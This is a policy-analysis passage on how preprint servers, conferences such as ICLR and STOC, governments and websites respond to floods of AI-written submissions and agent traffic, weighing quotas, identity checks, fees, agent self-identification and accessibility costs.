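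Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the quota, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. One month of data can't show what would have happened without the quota, and the total doesn't show whether the heaviest users cut back, which was the purpose of the rule.

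A quota on papers per person may not reduce the total number of submissions, because it doesn't limit how many people submit. It works well when a few people account for most of the volume, and badly when the growth comes from many people who each submit one paper.

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limited each author to 20 papers for 2027. ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of authors had more than 20 the year before. It also allowed only one paper from authors whose teams include nobody qualified to review. ICLR admits that this second rule gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or give away their names as co-authors on work they did not do.

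A quota also requires a way to identify users. Websites have traditionally kept out programs with CAPTCHAs, tests such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of photographs. These relied on software being worse than people at reading distorted text or recognising objects. Schmitz and colleagues cite 2024 research which found that CAPTCHAs no longer reliably identify human visitors. Making the tests harder would shut out many people before it shut out the best programs. The US tax agency's test, which asks callers to repeat phrases, has the same problem now that agents can converse by telephone.

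Even a perfect test of whether a user is human would be the wrong check for most purposes, because a user can pass it in person and then let an agent take over, and one person can pass it for many accounts. A booking site needs to count the places each person holds, which requires an identity check. With a verified identity, a user could let an agent do the booking and still get only one place.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed public services, partly because it would let an office enforce limits automatically and fill in parts of a form with information it already has. More than 100 jurisdictions have such systems, but their quality varies widely. People without documents or a suitable phone may be unable to use them, and everyone gives up some privacy. A limit on the number of filings also doesn't limit their length, so someone allowed one court filing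 can still make it 4,000 pages long.

### Five papers, public names and a video

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, and its 2027 edition combined several of these rules. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers worried about the number of papers, their quality, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. They made these changes:

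- no one may be an author of more than five submissions;
- submissions carry their authors' names and are public;
- authors must record a video explaining the work.

STOC asks for 20- to 30-minute videos. These restore an effort that writing a paper used to require, since someone who has worked on a proof for a year can explain it fairly easily. There is a little evidence that asking authors to explain their papers separates those who understand them from those who don't. An editor of the journal TMLR invited authors to discuss ten papers that were heading for immediate rejection, and most couldn't answer basic or technical questions. But the editor chose papers that already looked poor, and a scripted video is easier than a live conversation.

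STOC received about 800 papers in each of the two years before 2027. The organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 in 2027, or many more without new rules. The public list showed 1,665 submissions.

The rules didn't keep submissions near their old level. A limit of five papers per person affects only people who would have written more, and publishing names deters only those who fear embarrassment. Neither rule stops thousands of people from submitting one paper each.

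STOC might have received even more papers without the rules, but nobody knows how many. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%, but their deadlines came earlier, when AI tools were less advanced. Submissions to ICLR tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 despite the conference's own limits.

The number of submissions also doesn't measure success at the other two aims. Many of the additional papers may be good, since AI helps capable researchers prove more theorems. The videos were due one or two weeks after the papers, so authors who couldn't explain their work may have dropped out after the list appeared. Better evidence would be the number of papers per author before and after the change, the number of papers with no video, and the share that reviewers thought worth discussing.

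STOC also shifted some work to arXiv's volunteers by requiring authors to post their papers there before the 2 November deadline. arXiv's October total was only 1,789 higher than September's. Many STOC authors would have posted anyway, and some posted in other months, but one conference's rule can still noticeably increase the work of volunteers at another institution.

### What governments have done

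Schmitz and colleagues found some government response in 56% of the 84 surges in their dataset. Many of these responses were small or non-binding, such as advice on how to use AI. The table shows the more substantial kinds, which can overlap.

| Response | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added friction | 17% | Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation |
| Small redesigns | 15% | South Korea set up a service to check that case numbers are genuine |
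| AI tools for officials | 25% | Brazil improved its detection of AI-generated medical certificates |

Adding friction, such as a fee, is the quickest response because it needs little new technology. An office that already takes payments can raise a fee at once, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues think such measures would probably stop most surges, as they have before. But if officials don't prepare, friction may be their only option when a surge arrives, and it burdens poor and vulnerable applicants most.

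A narrower rule can avoid some of this harm. In the Netherlands, firms had been objecting to property valuations on owners' behalf and collecting a fee. The government stopped them from collecting fees on certain requests. This removed the firms' reason to file in bulk but left owners free to object.

AI tools let officials process more cases without turning anyone away, but the law often forbids fully automated decisions. The tools may also lead both sides to write more in response to each other. If a program can summarise a 400-page filing in seconds, people have less reason to keep filings short, and a judge still has to know whether the summary missed something.

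*When AI floods government services* (2026), by the Dutch research organisation TNO, warns that fees and identity checks conflict with the aim of accessible services. It also suggests paying some benefits automatically, without an application, to people whom the government already knows to be eligible. The office would rely on its own records instead of putting people through the ordeal of applying, and taxpayers would bear the cost of paying everyone who qualifies. Automatic payment also takes years to build and often needs new laws.

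Some services can use one answer to help many people. mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes freedom-of-information requests and the replies, so the next person with the same question may not need to ask, and more requests can eventually mean less work. A job centre could do something similar by correcting an error for everyone affected after the first successful objection, instead of waiting for thousands of chatbot-written letters. This doesn't work when people want conflicting outcomes, as in a dispute over whether to allow a new building.

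### Duties for agents and their developers

All these rules leave the work to the systems that agents visit. Agents, their developers or their users could be made responsible for some of it instead.

The simplest rule would require agents to identify themselves. Websites could then apply different limits to a search engine, a training crawler and an agent booking one restaurant table. Any program can copy a name, so the agent would need a digital signature that the site can check. Agents that identify themselves may be blocked or offered worse terms, so a voluntary rule would put their developers at a disadvantage, much as robots.txt now does to developers who follow it.

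Developers could also limit their agents' speed by default. The agent that Resy banned was checking for a table about 200 times an hour. If 1,000 users had agents like it, the site would receive 56 requests a second. If each agent checked every ten minutes, it would receive fewer than two. As a group, the users would get just as many tables. But if only one developer adopted the limit, its users would lose tables to people with faster agents, and it would probably lose customers. The site can remove the advantage of speed by keeping its own waiting list and offering each cancelled table to someone on it.

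A website that charges crawlers for each page can recover the cost of serving them, and it gives their operators a reason not to fetch the same page repeatedly. Charging works only if the site can recognise crawlers and block those that don't pay. Large publishers can negotiate a price, but crawlers may skip a small site that charges. Researchers and archives would also have to pay unless the site exempted them.

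An hourly charge would keep empty cars from circling more reliably than a charge per kilometre. In Adam Millard-Ball's study of San Francisco, parking cost $2.94 an hour, while circling cost $1.98 an hour at 14 km/h and $0.48 at 2 km/h. A charge of 7 cents per kilometre would make circling as expensive as parking at the higher speed. At the lower speed it would add only 14 cents an hour, so circling would still be cheaper and the car would stay in the traffic jam it had helped to cause. A charge of about $2.50 for each hour on the road would work at both speeds. The city would have to apply it only to empty cars, or accept that people stuck in traffic would pay too.

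### When blocking agents blocks people

A ban on agents is often easier to enforce than any of these rules, but it shuts out people who depend on agents. A blind person may use an agent because a website works badly with a screen reader. Someone who is ill may be unable to stay on hold for an hour, and someone who reads little German may need help with a court's form. Schmitz and colleagues warn that closing digital channels could prevent the improvements in access that agents might bring.

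A site could make exceptions for disabled users, but they would then have to fill in another form to prove their disability before booking a campsite. The exceptions also wouldn't help people whose difficulty is language or long working hours.

Limits on conduct avoid much of this problem. If a park allows one lottery entry per person, it doesn't matter who or what completes the form. The same is true when a restaurant takes a deposit or a court limits the length of filings. People who need an agent can use one, and having a faster agent helps little. If a limit depends on proof of identity, the park or court still has to offer an alternative, such as a staffed counter, for people who can't provide that proof.
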